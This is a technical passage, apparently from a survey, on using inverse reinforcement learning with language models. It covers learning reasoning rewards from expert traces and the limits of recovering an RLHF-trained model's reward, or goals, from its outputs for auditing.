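Expert demonstrations can also include the steps that lead to an answer. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) adapted AIRL to these reasoning traces in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A classifier trained only to separate expert traces from the model's may learn to recognise the expert's writing style, so they also count the model's traces as good examples when the final answer matches the expert's. The bad examples are model traces with a different answer and expert traces with deliberately added errors.

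They compared this method, R-AIRL, with SFT on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of questions. The best version of R-AIRL did better than SFT in seven of the nine combinations, all except Llama 3.1-8B on the general science and medical questions. On school mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B answered 85.8% of questions correctly with R-AIRL and 70.1% with SFT. Scoring only the end of each trace usually worked better than scoring every token.

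Fanconi and colleagues also used the same reward to choose among 16 answers, which improved accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points, and to locate reasoning errors, which it did with up to 86.1% accuracy. SFT alone provides no separate reward for this. However, the classifier also learns from the model's own wrong answers, which SFT doesn't use, so the higher test scores don't show that IRL learns more from the demonstrations. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) takes a related approach that needs only questions and expert answers. It trains a model to reason its way to expert-like answers while a critic, which also reasons, tries to distinguish the model's answers from the experts'.

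### Reading a model's goals from its outputs

IRL might also help auditors find out what a trained model is optimising. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested this on two Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters) that they had trained with RLHF to write less toxic text. They used maximum margin IRL, which has no entropy model. The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84% and 89% accuracy. Retraining the smaller model with its recovered reward cut the probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% for the original reward.

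This shows that IRL can recover a usable reward, but not that it can discover an unknown goal. The researchers trained the reward on pairs of non-toxic outputs from the RLHF model and toxic outputs from the earlier model, so the training data already separated outputs by toxicity. The reward was also not unique. Eight versions of it from the same run classified text about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxicity while others mainly rewarded its absence.

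The reference matters even more in the KL-regularised model. Suppose an auditor sees only that a model stays 55% of the time, and assumes α = 1. If the reference model stayed 90% of the time, leaving has the higher reward by 2. If the reference model chose evenly, staying has the higher reward by 0.2. If the reference model also stayed 55% of the time, the two rewards are equal. More samples of the model's output would not help the auditor choose between these three possibilities.

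An auditor who has the earlier model can compute the log-ratio directly, but it would equal the training reward (up to a constant for each prompt) only if training had reached the exact optimum and α were known. The auditor can also compute a log-ratio for a model trained only with SFT, which uses no explicit reward. Finding a reward that fits a model's outputs is therefore not evidence that the model is pursuing it.
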